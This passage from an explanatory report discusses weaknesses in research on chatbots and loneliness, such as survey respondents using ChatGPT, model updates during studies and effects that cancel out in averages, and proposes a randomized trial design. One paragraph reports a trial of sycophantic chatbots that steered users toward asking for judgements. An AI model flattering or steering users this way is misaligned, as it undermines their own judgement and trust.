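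Monthly surveys would help show the order in which the three things changed. But a long illness could still affect several months of answers, so the surest test would be to change the mediator directly, for instance by helping some chatbot users arrange regular evenings with friends.

### Paid online samples

Many of these studies recruited people through Prolific, which pays them to take part. Frequent ChatGPT users might let ChatGPT answer the questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) checked this by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 studies they had completed on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of the completed studies, and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of those cases.

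Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of answers reduced an effect of 0.40 to 0.36, so help with 1% should usually make little difference. But the odds of AI help roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use, so the answers most likely to be affected are those of heavy users, the people this field most needs to hear from. About half of the cases of AI help involved ratings, choices or exact answers, so checking only written answers for signs of AI would miss many of them.

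The choice of participants is a more serious limitation. People who fill in paid surveys may spend more time at home and at a computer than most, and have fewer colleagues nearby. If so, chatbots would replace less of their everyday contact, and the results could understate the effect on someone like Ruth, who works in a busy office. People who agree to share private conversations are an even narrower group. Of the 932 people who started the survey by Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified to donate their chat histories and 52 finished the study.

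### Models that change before the results appear

Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues talked to GPT-4o, but by 2026 other researchers were testing the replies of GPT-5.6. A newer model may give better advice, remember more about users or agree with them less often, and any of these differences could change its effect on people.

Models can also change during a study. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026 without access to the company's update records. If an update made the characters more affectionate, heavy users would have experienced more of the change than light users. The results would then mix the effect of heavy use with the effect of the update.

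The model can also affect how people use a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues analysed about 95,000 messages from 1,015 people in a trial of sycophantic AI. Chatbots that favoured a particular side led people to ask more often for a judgement or decision. A company could therefore change how people use its chatbot by changing the model, without anyone deciding to use it differently. Researchers should at least record which model each person talked to, and in a trial they could also keep the same version throughout.

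### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a chatbot makes a fifth of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation, makes another fifth less lonely by the same amount and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is zero, even though the chatbot has affected two in five users.

If chatbot use made some people lonelier and others less lonely, the spread of loneliness scores could help show it. But if the effects were unrelated to how lonely people were at first, the standard deviation would grow by only about 5%, and researchers would need roughly 3,500 people per group to detect that.

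Counting how many people became more or less lonely doesn't solve the problem. Owen may be less lonely in June than in March because he is getting over the breakup, even if the chatbot slowed his recovery. To estimate how a given kind of use affects one person, researchers would need to measure that person repeatedly with and without it, much as in the Dutch project on adolescents' social media use.

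### A better trial

The best way to compare kinds of use would be to randomly assign existing users of a general assistant to be encouraged towards one kind for several months. Participants should already sometimes use the assistant for both practical and personal matters, so that they could plausibly do more of either. Researchers should invite a random sample of users through the assistant itself, as well as any they recruit through paid survey sites.

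Each participant would get a weekly message for six months. One group would get suggestions for practical tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a report. Another would get suggestions for personal conversations, such as talking about how the week had gone. A third would get tips about the app's settings. Nobody would have to follow the suggestions, so a participant who couldn't sleep could still talk to the chatbot at two in the morning.

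Software would record use on both phones and computers and label each conversation by type. Researchers could protect privacy by collecting only the labels, as Cheng and colleagues did. Because labels often miss the motive, the software should also ask users what they wanted immediately after a small random sample of conversations. Researchers should have people check some labels by hand and make sure errors are equally common among lonely users and others.

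The main comparison would be between the groups as assigned, including the many people who would ignore the suggestions, so the measured effect would be smaller. Suppose the personal suggestions lead 30% of people to have many more personal conversations, and this makes those people lonelier by 0.20 standard deviations. The average difference from the group that got tips about settings would be only 0.06 standard deviations.

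To detect that difference, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group if loneliness at the start of the trial correlates at 0.8 with loneliness later. To allow for a fifth of them dropping out, they would need to recruit nearly 2,000 per group, or about 6,000 for a trial with three groups. At the $22.25 that Zhao and colleagues paid each participant for completing the surveys, payments would total about $134,000, and a six-month trial would probably need to pay more.

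Researchers could then divide 0.06 by 0.30 to recover the effect of 0.20 on the people whose use changed. This works only if the messages affect loneliness through chatbot use alone and don't shift some people's use in the opposite direction. A message about personal matters might also prompt someone to ring a friend. Researchers could check for this by asking about contact with friends in the first few days, before participants had many conversations with the chatbot.

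The researchers should measure loneliness, contact with friends and emotional dependence every month, then again three months after the messages stop. They should also publish their main comparison in advance and use the same loneliness questionnaire throughout.

The personal suggestions could harm some participants, so researchers would need to exclude high-risk people, watch for signs of distress and set rules for stopping early. They could also reverse the trial by encouraging people who already use chatbots for company to talk to someone they know instead. That would be safer, but it would test the combined effect of less chatbot use and more human contact.

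Researchers could use the same design to compare venting with problem-solving by changing the suggestions. They could also switch some people between kinds of use every two months to see whether individuals respond differently. But one period may affect the next. Zhao and colleagues still found lower loneliness two weeks after people were free to use AI again, so researchers would need to leave at least several weeks between periods and check that the earlier effect had faded.
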